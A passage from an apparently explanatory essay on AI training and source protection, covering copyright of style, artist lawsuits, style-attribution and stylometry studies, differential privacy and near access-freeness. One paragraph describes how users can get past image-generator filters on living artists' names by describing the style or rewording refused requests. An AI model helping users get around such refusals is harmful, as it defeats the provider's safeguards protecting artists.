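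Blending matters much less to a claim about style, because that claim is weak even when an output imitates only one author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas Report* (July 2024) explains why. Many artists had asked for protection against imitation by AI. One wrote that the top search result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's work. The Office took these concerns seriously but concluded that protecting style would conflict with the rule against protecting ideas. It also thought that the elements of a style usually can't be defined separately from a particular work, and it saw policy reasons not to grant property-like rights in style. It recommended excluding style from a new federal right over digital replicas, but said this conclusion could change if existing laws prove inadequate.

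The Office cites a 2023 ruling that "Style, no matter how creative, is an idea". It also cites Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar who disagrees, arguing that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time and that courts already protect interests that span several works. Fictional characters are probably the most familiar example. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, told the Office that a style one can identify only by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect. Her argument is a problem for Moayeri and colleagues, who hope their software will help artists argue their case in court, because the software analyzes many pictures together.

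Even if the company had trained a program on Nora's scripts alone and announced that Mira "writes like Nora", Nora couldn't use copyright to claim the style as hers. Adding 3,000 other writers therefore takes little protection away from her. Step 3 of the blending argument is roughly true of style, but for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the number of sources.

Nora might have a better claim over her name. The Office points to the Lanham Act, a federal law against misleading uses of names and trademarks, and to the right of publicity, which in some states may cover a performer's style if the public closely identifies it with that performer. Under these laws it matters whether people connect the output with Nora, so blending her style with others and dropping her name would give the company some protection.

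### The artists' lawsuit

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the longest-running test of these questions. McKernan and other artists filed the suit in January 2023 against companies that make or offer image generators. At first they argued, among other things, that every image a generator produced was an unlawful adaptation of its training images, though they acknowledged that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular one. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint that October and doubted that the adaptation theory could succeed without substantial similarity. In 2024 he let an amended complaint go forward, including the theory that the models themselves contain copies of the artists' works.

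The case hasn't reached trial. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) that the case now consists of copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney alone. In September 2026 the judge moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, when he will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He wrote that he didn't expect to allow further delays.

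EVOX, which produces photographs of cars, is suing three of the same companies over about 104,000 of its pictures. In October 2026 the companies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. This is a defence argument, not a ruling, and it doesn't rely on blending, since it would apply equally if one photographer had taken every picture.

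### Programs that name the artist

Even if the law doesn't protect style, it matters whether anyone can trace a style to a person, because laws on names and endorsement may depend on it, and AI companies' own rules do depend on it.

One way to measure style is to train a classifier to assign each picture to an artist on a fixed list. Moayeri and colleagues collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists and set aside some of each artist's work for testing. Their classifier named the right artist for 72.8% of these test paintings. When it judged a set of paintings by one artist, and named an artist only if it attributed at least half the paintings to them, it identified 89.3% of the artists correctly.

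They then gave three image generators the titles of real paintings together with the artists' names. On average, the classifier recognised only 20.2% of the artists in the resulting images. Most of the 16 artists whose styles it recognised most reliably were unsurprising, such as Van Gogh and Monet, but the living artists Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka were also among them. These were early generators, so the 20.2% is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

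A second program by the same researchers gives pictures short labels and looks for combinations of labels that occur in only one artist's work. It found the combination "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic" only in the work of Gustave Loiseau. This is like singling someone out with quasi-identifiers, but the result depends heavily on the labelling, because most people would say those three labels also describe many paintings by Monet.

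Somepalli and colleagues used embeddings instead. Training moved the embeddings of pictures with the same artist or style label closer together and those of other pictures further apart. The program also learned to give similar embeddings to a picture and a flipped, rotated or resized copy. The researchers left out blurring and colour changes, which are common in this kind of training, because they would alter the style. In a collection of paintings by 1,119 artists, the painting with the embedding most similar to a given painting's was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 0.09% by chance.

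The program's mistakes often involved artists from the same movement, as one would expect if artists share much of their style with others. It confused Monet with Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, and Picasso with Georges Braque. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) examined scores from the same program and found that it also confused Zurbarán with Velázquez, and even Gustav Klimt with Mary Cassatt, who don't belong to the same tradition. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a generator copied one particular artist.

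A program can also appear to recognise a movement when it is really recognising individual painters. *Style or Signature?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two, using ten works by each of 32 artists. The test removes an artist's other works from the reference collection before the program classifies a painting by that artist, so the program has to identify the movement from other people's work.

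Artists may see less of their own style in AI imitations than automatic measures suggest. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *The Art That Poses Back*, had ChatGPT imitate three works by each of 12 contemporary artists, then asked the artists how much they recognised their own style. The average rating was 3.58 out of 10. Five automatic measures of the distance between originals and imitations ranged from 0.06, for colour and texture, to 0.67, for the overall look.

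The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT copied surfaces well but failed to reproduce composition. However, they had asked it for a "different composition and concept", which explains at least part of that gap. They also note that the artists' average grade, converted to a distance of 0.64, almost equals one of the automatic scores. That is probably a coincidence, because nothing shows that the two scales use the same units.

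### Several artists in one prompt

People often ask for mixed styles. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, looked at 10,000 prompts from Midjourney users and found that 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several. So about two in five of the prompts that named an artist asked for a blend.

One study tested whether a program can tell from a picture which artists its prompt named. It generated 1.95 million pictures from prompts that named one, two or three of 110 artists. Some prompts were as simple as "a picture of the ocean in the style of" an artist, while others were long and detailed, like those real users write.

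Each name added to a prompt changed the picture less than the one before. With simple prompts, pictures made with no name and with one name had a similarity of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical embeddings. The similarity was 0.71 between pictures made with one and two names, and 0.78 between those made with two and three. With detailed prompts the figures were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.87, so each name made less difference than with simple prompts.

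The artists also became harder to identify. In the table, a score of 100 means that a program put all the named artists at the top of its list of 100 candidates:

| Method | Prompts | Two artists | Three artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on blends | Simple | 78 | 62 |
| Program trained on blends | Detailed | 45 | 35 |
| Style embeddings | Simple | 38 | 25 |
| Style embeddings | Detailed | 19 | 13 |
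| Guessing | Either | 3 | 3 |

The embeddings in the table come from Somepalli and colleagues' program. The other program did much better, but the researchers had trained it on blends from 100 combinations of artists and tested it on the same combinations with new prompts. It could have learned what each pair looks like without learning to find either artist in an unfamiliar mixture. There are 4,950 possible pairs of 100 artists, and its score on the other pairs might be closer to the embeddings' score.

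For ten artists who weren't in the training data, the scores didn't clearly drop when the number of names rose from two to three. But with only ten candidates, a random guess is more likely to be right when more of them are correct.

In the same study, Su and colleagues' program named the right artist for 43.9% of pictures with one name in the prompt when they trained it on generated pictures, but for 16.5% when they trained it only on real art. The version trained on generated pictures had apparently learned how the generators render each name, which may differ a good deal from how the artist paints. That makes it useful for working out what somebody typed, but its answers are weaker evidence about whose style a viewer would see. The difference in accuracy also means that Moayeri and colleagues' classifier, which was trained only on real art, may have missed imitations that another program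 would catch.

Naming several artists doesn't guarantee an even blend. Somepalli and colleagues tried pairs drawn from five artists and found that the style the generator could reproduce better usually dominated the picture, whichever name came first. Picasso and Klimt were an exception, perhaps because the generator imitated both about equally well. This was a small test, but *Style Composition within Distinct LoRA modules for Traditional Art* (2025) describes a similar problem with merging add-ons that each contain one style. Often one style takes over the whole picture, or both lose what made them distinctive. If one style takes over, a company that typed ten names to be safe might end up with a fairly plain imitation of one person.

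None of these experiments goes beyond three names, while Mira has thousands of unnamed sources. A test for her would need a comparison group. Researchers could train one generator with a particular illustrator's work and another without it, then check whether people who know the illustrator see more of that style in the first generator's pictures. If they see just as much in both, the style probably came from other artists who work in a similar way.

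### Imitating one author's prose

The best evidence on prose concerns single authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. All received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen.

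The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, further training a separate version on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. The same 28 writers and 516 members of the public with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw a real passage by the author being imitated.

The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. (The figures for prompted models are conversions from the study's odds ratios.)

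| | Writers: style | Writers: quality | Public: style | Public: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Expert readers had clearly preferred the human writers' passages, but after fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author, they clearly preferred the models' passages. The fine-tuned models did better than the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had published made little difference. The models' passages shared few word sequences with the originals, so the models seem to have learned the style without reproducing the books' text.

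The results call for some caution because each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage and had learned from the author's complete works, while the human writers were given 20 excerpts. Members of the public also agreed very little with one another about which passage was closer in style. But these limits are unlikely to explain a change this large, and newer models are probably better at the task than GPT-4o was.

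Copyright doesn't protect style, even when an output imitates only one author, as each of these does. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this, and their legal case instead concerns the copying of books for training and its effect on the market for those books.

### Counting common words

Stylometry identifies authors by their habits of language, which a computer can count. It relies heavily on words such as "the", "but" and "upon", which writers use without much thought and whose frequency varies little with the subject. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such words to attribute 12 disputed essays in the *Federalist Papers* to James Madison instead of Alexander Hamilton. Hamilton often wrote "upon", while Madison hardly ever did.

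A common modern method, Burrows's Delta, compares texts $A$ and $B$ on $n$ frequent words:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i(A) - z_i(B)|$$

Here $z_i$ is how many standard deviations a text's use of word $i$ is above or below the average for a group of authors. The author with the smallest distance is the best candidate.

This formula gives a rough idea of what blending would do to Mira's scripts. Suppose a blend uses each word exactly as often as its sources do on average, and that authors' habits are independent and follow bell curves. The expected distances are then:

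| Authors in the blend | Distance to a source | Distance to another author |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With 100 words, chance moves each distance by about 0.06. Both authors in a blend of two would stand out clearly. Sources in a blend of ten would be only slightly closer than outsiders, and in a blend of a hundred nobody could tell sources from outsiders this way. A program that has to choose one author would tend to pick the one with the most ordinary habits, who might not have contributed to the blend at all, because the blend is close to the average for the whole group.

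Real AI prose isn't a plain average, though. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, a detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, and those passages contained many clichés. A stylometrist who examined Mira's scripts might therefore notice the model's habits before any writer's. The detector flagged only 3% of the passages from models fine-tuned on one author. A further experiment could fine-tune a model on two authors, then five, then twenty, and test at each stage whether stylometry or devoted readers can still pick out the sources from a list that also includes similar authors whose books weren't used.

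### Protections built around one artist

Artists have also tried to protect themselves with software. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. These changes are barely noticeable, but they move the picture's embedding towards a different style, so a model fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style. Later research has found that determined imitators can often weaken or remove this kind of protection. As Moayeri and colleagues point out, it also does nothing for unprotected pictures already online.

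Glaze makes most sense against someone who collects one artist's pictures to imitate that artist. It offers much less protection when the artist's altered pictures are a tiny part of a collection of millions, because the generator can learn a similar style from other artists who paint that way. Similarly, Murata and colleagues' invented character survived when its near-duplicate was still available.

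AI companies' rules also often concern one artist at a time. In July 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, OpenAI said its image generator DALL·E 3 would decline requests for the style of a living artist, and Microsoft let living artists ask it to limit pictures associated with their names. In March 2025, when users of a newer OpenAI generator were turning their photographs into images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, OpenAI said it refused requests for the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles.

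This is close to an identifiability test, but its boundary is odd. Many people worked on Ghibli's films, but the public associates their look mainly with Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive. A user who can't ask for Miyazaki's style can ask for the studio's and get much the same result. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that a Ghibli-style output has no one-to-one link to particular training images, so tracing the output to particular pictures wouldn't settle whose style it is.

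Blending artists' names is a poor way around a filter that blocks prompts naming living artists, because the filter can block a prompt with ten names as easily as a prompt with one. Describing the style without naming anyone is more likely to work. Su and colleagues found that two newer image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, barely responded to artists' names, but thought users might still get the styles by describing them. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that language models should refuse to imitate individual authors except in parody, but admit that users can get around refusals by rewording their requests.

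Websites where people share pictures have a harder job, because they usually don't see the prompt. Some forbid pictures made by naming an artist in the prompt. Su and colleagues tested whether software could enforce this rule by telling from a picture whether its prompt named any artist. The best programs were right about 92.5% of the time for simple prompts and 71% for detailed ones, which are the kind people actually write. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

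## Mathematical limits on how much any one source can influence an output

If today's software can't find a source's face or style in a blend, better software may still find it next year. A company could avoid this problem by proving that no single source had much influence on the output. If Mira would almost certainly have come out the same without Nora's scripts, nobody could learn much about Nora from Mira, whatever software they used, and Mira's lines would be very unlikely to copy Nora's. This version of the blending argument is harder to rebut than those that depend on nobody recognising a source.

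Computer scientists have proposed two main ways to guarantee such limits. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Near access-freeness, designed for copyright, limits how much more likely a model is to produce an output than one that wasn't trained on a given work.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Let $D$ be a collection of data and $D'$ the same collection with one person's data removed. Let $M$ be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a collection into an output such as a table or a trained model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

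$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one person can matter. At ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, one person's data can make an output at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely. δ is an allowance for rare failures, and publishers usually keep it far below one divided by the number of people. The EDPB's with-and-without comparison has a similar form, but it concerns one dataset and one conclusion about one person. This inequality has to hold for everyone, for every output and for any data the company might have collected.

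Publishers usually satisfy this definition by adding random noise. Suppose the company averages six voices, each between 50 and 300 hertz. Swapping one speaker for another could move the average by up to 250/6, or about 42 hertz. (A common variant of the definition swaps one person's data instead of removing it.) For ε = 1, the company can add noise with an average size of 42 hertz, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. Dana's voice moved the exact average from 120 to 140 hertz, which revealed that she took part. With the noise, any published pitch is at most 1.6 times as likely with her as without her, but Mira's pitch might end up at 95 or 210 hertz. With 4,000 speakers, the same guarantee needs noise averaging only 0.06 hertz, too little for anyone to hear.

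The company needs to add more noise to each output if it publishes more of them, because their epsilons add up, as *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose it wants to publish 200 averages about the 4,000 speakers with a total ε of 1. If it splits this equally, each average gets an ε of 0.005 and needs 200 times as much noise, which for pitch would be about 12 hertz. More careful accounting reduces the noise needed. The attacks on published averages also got stronger as publishers released more of them.

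### What epsilon means for an attacker

The definition also limits membership inference. Let $S$ be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to conclude that a person took part. The chance of such an output is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high when the person did take part as when they didn't, again leaving δ aside. An attacker who wrongly flags 5% of outsiders can therefore detect at most $0.05 \times e^{\varepsilon}$ of the members. (When ε is large, the swapped inequality gives a tighter limit.) The table also shows how sure an attacker could become after starting at 50%:

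| ε | Largest change in probability | Attacker's certainty, at most | Members detected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 37% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 99.4% |

An attacker with 10,000 exact averages about 1,000 people could detect 94% of them at the same false alarm rate. If the publisher had protected those averages with ε = 1, no attack could have detected more than about 14%. This limit doesn't depend on the attack method or on what the attacker knows, so it applies even to attacks not yet invented and to attackers who know everyone else in the data. It also applies to anything people later do with the output, including prompting a model a million times.

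At ε = 5, however, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks often succeed much less than the limit allows, so a model with ε = 5 may still be quite safe, but the evidence for that comes from testing rather than from the proof. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon has therefore said very little about how strong its guarantee is.

### Ten people, or one person ten times

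The limit for a group is much weaker than the limit for one person. Removing each person can change an output's probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the limit for ten people is $e^{10\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1, this is about 22,000. An output with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without the ten could have a chance of about 2% with them. For a thousand illustrators who share a style, the limit is too large to be a useful restriction, and the company could satisfy the definition even if the look of Mira's surroundings came entirely from those thousand people.

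The same arithmetic applies to one person who supplied ten records. Whoever sets up the guarantee decides what counts as one unit of data. If the company protects each script with ε = 1 and has collected ten of Nora's, the limit for Nora herself is again about 22,000. To give her ε = 1, the company would have to treat all her scripts as one unit. That requires more noise and knowing which scripts are hers, including any she wrote under another name.

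The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects, as Google's language model VaultGemma shows. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They count repeated sequences as separate units, and their sampling could include a document up to seven times. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the limit on its influence would be a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, even though the stated ε is 2. A writer with hundreds of articles online therefore has no meaningful person-level guarantee.

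### Facts about a population

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts. Suppose 3,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have diabetes. At ε = 1, the hospital can publish that count with noise that averages one patient, so the published rate will still be 30%. An insurer could use that rate to charge John Smith more. As in the EDPB's comparison, this doesn't count against the hospital, because the rate would have been almost the same without his data.

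Relatives are as hard a case for differential privacy as they were for the EDPB. Bai and colleagues write that differential privacy treats a database without a person's own record as the risk-free baseline for that person, even if it still contains their brother's DNA. An alternative, Pufferfish privacy, can account for such connections, but some procedures that satisfy it leak nothing when run once and reveal the entire database when run again. Bai and colleagues proved that preventing this requires extra conditions that closely resemble differential privacy.

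### Training a model with noise

During ordinary training, a computer works out how each example would change the model's settings and applies the combined change. Engineers can make this process differentially private by shrinking any example's change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example can move the settings far, and by adding random noise to the combined change before applying it. VaultGemma's training repeated this process 100,000 times. Each round used about 518,000 sequences, because noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples.

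Google already uses models with differential privacy guarantees in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, announced that all of its neural networks for predicting the next word had these guarantees. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a newer system that protects everything a device contributes, not just one message.

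The guarantee is measured in zCDP, a related quantity for which smaller numbers also mean more protection. A new English model reached 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. A standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion, gives epsilons of at most about 4.7 and 8.3. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast and changed suggestions about as often with the new model as with the old one. For somebody with hundreds of messages on one phone, an epsilon of 4.7 for the whole device is probably better protection than an epsilon of 2 for each passage. According to the table above, though, neither is a strong guarantee on its own.

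Much of the improvement came from using each device less often. In an earlier run of 5,000 rounds, a device could take part up to eight times. The new system collects everything in advance, so it can plan the rounds and limit each device to three. The old schedule would have needed nearly twice as much noise to reach a zCDP of 0.232.

No formula lets users see whether a company added the noise. The new system addresses this problem too. Phones now encrypt their data so that only programs on a public list can process it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Outsiders can read and check those programs, but the hardware has known weaknesses, so some trust is still necessary.

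### The cost in quality

The Gboard result may be a poor guide to larger models. Daly and colleagues have used the system only for models with up to 10 million settings, and predicting the next word of a text message depends mostly on phrases that millions of people use. VaultGemma has a billion settings and had to learn about the world in general, and private training reduced its performance much more. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A Google model of similar size trained without privacy protection scored 40%, and a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, scored 6%. Sinha and colleagues say that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

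In return, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. Its developers took about a million passages from its training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, while every ordinary model in the same family produced some.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a less obvious cost. They trained an older language model further on new Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write about topics in them. An automatic checker compared the model's claims with the original articles. On AI topics, most of which were newer than the model's earlier training, the share of correct claims was:

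| Further training | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| With ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. When the scores are averaged by topic, the drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance, but human judges saw a larger difference. In the better texts, they found support in the source for 54% of claims from models trained without differential privacy and 32% from models trained with it. The privately trained models also made up false information about what they had failed to learn.

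Further tests showed that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times. This is expected, because the privacy guarantee requires hiding any fact found in only one passage. Training Mira this way would therefore tend to remove whatever was unusual about her sources. Nora's abandoned jokes might survive if many other writers used them, or if the company protected each script individually and had collected many of hers.

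On 4 June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce forbade the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to add noise to any published statistic. This bans differential privacy, because a useful output can't satisfy the definition without randomness. The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives accuracy and objectivity as its aims and "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping, as the preferred alternative.

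Dwork's *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a post that other leading researchers also signed, argues that the result will be less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Grouping doesn't stop the kind of subtraction that exposed the sixth engineer's salary. In Dwork's example, the Bureau publishes only the combined staff of a town's one brewery and one bottling company. If the brewery is a public company that reports its own staff numbers, anyone can subtract them to find the bottler's. Officials have since conceded that the ban will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

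### Near access-freeness

Differential privacy may be stricter than copyright requires. A model may seriously invade a patient's privacy by revealing one yes-or-no fact, but taking one such fact from a script does not infringe copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore proposes a guarantee that covers a model's outputs but not its internal settings.

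For each copyrighted work $C$, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

The number $k$ is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the limit. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing something substantially similar to Nora's script, a model with $k = 1$ has a chance of at most two in a trillion.

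Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, but two models are enough:

1. Split the training data in half, with each work in one half only.
2. Train one model on each half. For any given work, one of the two has never seen it.
3. For each possible output, take the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. Scale these lower probabilities up so that they add to 1.

Suppose each model has memorised one script and outputs it half the time. Otherwise both write the same two new scripts, with the same probabilities:

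| Output | First model | Second model | Lower of the two | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's script (first half of the data) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omar's script (second half) | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New script A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| New script B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each of the two models copied half the time, but the final model never did, because only one of the two was likely to produce any given memorised script.

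The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the two models disagree. Their total variation distance $d$ is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical models and 1 for models with nothing in common. The lower probabilities add up to $1 - d$, and scaling them up multiplies each one by $1/(1-d)$. This gives

$$k \le -\log_2(1 - d)$$

In the table, $d$ is 0.5, so the bound is one bit, and copying is at most twice as likely as it is with the model that never saw the work. If $d$ were 0.99, copying could be up to 100 times as likely.

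Nobody can list every possible script and compare its probabilities, so Vyas and colleagues also give a practical version. An ordinary model generates an output, and a program rejects it if the ordinary model was much more likely to produce it than at least one of the two models trained on half the data. They tested this on a set of small photographs to which they had added many copies of two pictures, with all the copies of one picture in one half and all the copies of the other in the other half. All three models had memorised pictures, but the filtered model was very unlikely to produce either of the two copied ones.

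The method needs no added noise, and the final model is at least as close to each of the two models trained on half the data as those two are to each other. But if a fan site's copy of Nora's script ends up in the other half, both models may memorise it, and taking the lower of their two probabilities won't remove it. Vyas and colleagues also deliberately protect one work at a time. A model that draws on Nora's whole career without relying on any single script passes their test. That is the right result if the only aim is to enforce copyright, which doesn't cover her style.

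### How such a model can still copy

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, first published in 2025, Cohen (2026) proved that near access-free models can still let people copy training data word for word. His method is similar to the one he used to attack k-anonymity. He builds a system that satisfies the definition but still fails to protect anyone.

In the first proof, the user's prompt contains only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Suppose Nora wrote the only script in the collection about a retired diver who opens a bakery in a lighthouse. The training method secretly builds a lookup table from ideas to scripts. When a user asks for a story about such a diver, the first model returns Nora's script every time. The second model wasn't trained on the script, so it almost always generates a different story, but like most language models it gives every possible text at least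 a tiny probability. For Nora's script, this might be one in $10^{300}$.

The procedure now takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text. Nora's script gets one in $10^{300}$, and every other text gets zero because the first model only ever produces Nora's script. The procedure then scales these numbers up to add to 1, so the final model returns her script with certainty. This is consistent with the theorem by Vyas and colleagues. The two models hardly overlap for this prompt, so the theorem allows copying to be $10^{300}$ times as likely as from the safe model.

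Requiring a small $k$ for every prompt would not fix this if the user can send many prompts, as Cohen's second proof shows. Suppose the training data is a long string of zeros and ones, and the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. Another model slightly biases its answer to each prompt toward the corresponding digit of the data. Its answer to prompt number 57, for example, is 1 about 53.6% of the time if the 57th digit is 1, and 46.4% of the time if it is 0. This model satisfies the definition with $k = 0.1$. A user who sends that prompt 10,000 times will see about 5,360 ones or about 4,640, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than 150. The user can recover every digit of the collection this way, although no single answer contains anything worth protecting.

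Differential privacy blocks this attack because its guarantee covers the trained model itself, and therefore the answers to any number of prompts. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, so the total influence it allows grows with the number of answers.

No company would build either of Cohen's models, and he accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings. But he also describes an attack on real image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, in which a picture's original caption produced a copy 0.4% of the time. Generating many images and keeping the closest raised this to 13.6%, and specially written prompts raised it to 77%. The attack tested a version of the protection that differed from the original, so Cohen treats the results as good evidence of a weakness but not as proof.

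### The clean room

Cohen's alternative is meant to protect "blameless" users, who do nothing to cause copying. No guarantee about a model can prevent all copying, because anyone can paste in a script and ask for it back.

The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description of what it does, so any resemblance can't come from copying. Cohen imagines each user working with a model trained on data that excludes a particular work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work, their chance of producing something substantially similar in that setting is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any work with the real model. Under mild assumptions, this definition excludes models that let a user copy works by supplying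 only the ideas in them.

Cohen then proved that differentially private training is clean if the data is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from each copyrighted work. A golden collection could contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

The condition is necessary because of the group arithmetic. In a golden collection, removing a work and everything derived from it removes at most one item, so the chance of copying that work rises by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the collection contained ten copies, the limit would be $e^{10\varepsilon}$. Adding the risks for all $N$ copyrighted works behind the collection gives

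$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

This is quite demanding. Suppose one of the company's writers uses a model trained on 20,000 copyrighted scripts and accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of copying any of them. Ignoring δ, her chance of copying in the clean room would have to be below about one in 54 million at ε = 1, and below one in 3 billion at ε = 5. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could get this chance down to between one in a million and one in a billion. He thinks the formula is too pessimistic because it adds in the risk of copying works that are nothing like what the user is writing.

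Cohen also acknowledges that building a golden collection large enough to train a leading model from scratch is "hopeless", although he thinks one with tens of thousands of items might be feasible at considerable expense. That may be enough to adapt an existing model, but the guarantee would then cover only the added data, not what the model learned before. He also concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. His case that people should be able to avoid copying works they know well rests mainly on conviction: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it."

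He suggests a rule that avoids this last problem. When a model copies a work, its provider would pay if the work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can check. Otherwise, the user would bear the risk. This seems fairer than making users liable for resemblances they couldn't detect, but it makes sense only if the provider also used differential privacy.

### Too strict and too lenient

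Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) object in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* to using either guarantee as a test for infringement. Both guarantees are designed to limit a work's influence, but copyright law permits a lot of influence and even encourages some of it.

The guarantees are too strict because they limit lawful uses along with unlawful ones. Anyone may copy a work whose copyright has expired, or take facts and methods from one that is still protected. Sometimes the law even allows people to use protected expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew took a good deal of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court accepted that such a parody could be fair use. A model trained without the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a near access-free model would also be unlikely to write it.

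They are also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. If a developer trained a model on the portraits but not the photograph, the model's outputs might still infringe Goldsmith's copyright. Removing her photograph would change nothing, since it was never in the training data, and someone applying the test carelessly would conclude that it had no influence.

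One could try to make near access-freeness less strict by choosing safe models that were trained on a work but use it only in permitted ways. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is difficult because a near access-free model has to stay close to all of its safe models. If the safe model for Orbison's song can write the parody, but the safe model for an unrelated song was never trained on Orbison, the second model will block the parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would prefer to use such measures to help courts judge how original a work is, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

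Cohen agrees with nearly all of this, and calls the idea that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy a "straw man". He is looking for conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, which he argues can be stricter than the law but not more lenient. That is why he requires golden data. In a golden collection, Warhol's portraits and Goldsmith's photograph would count as connected, so at most one of the pictures could stay.

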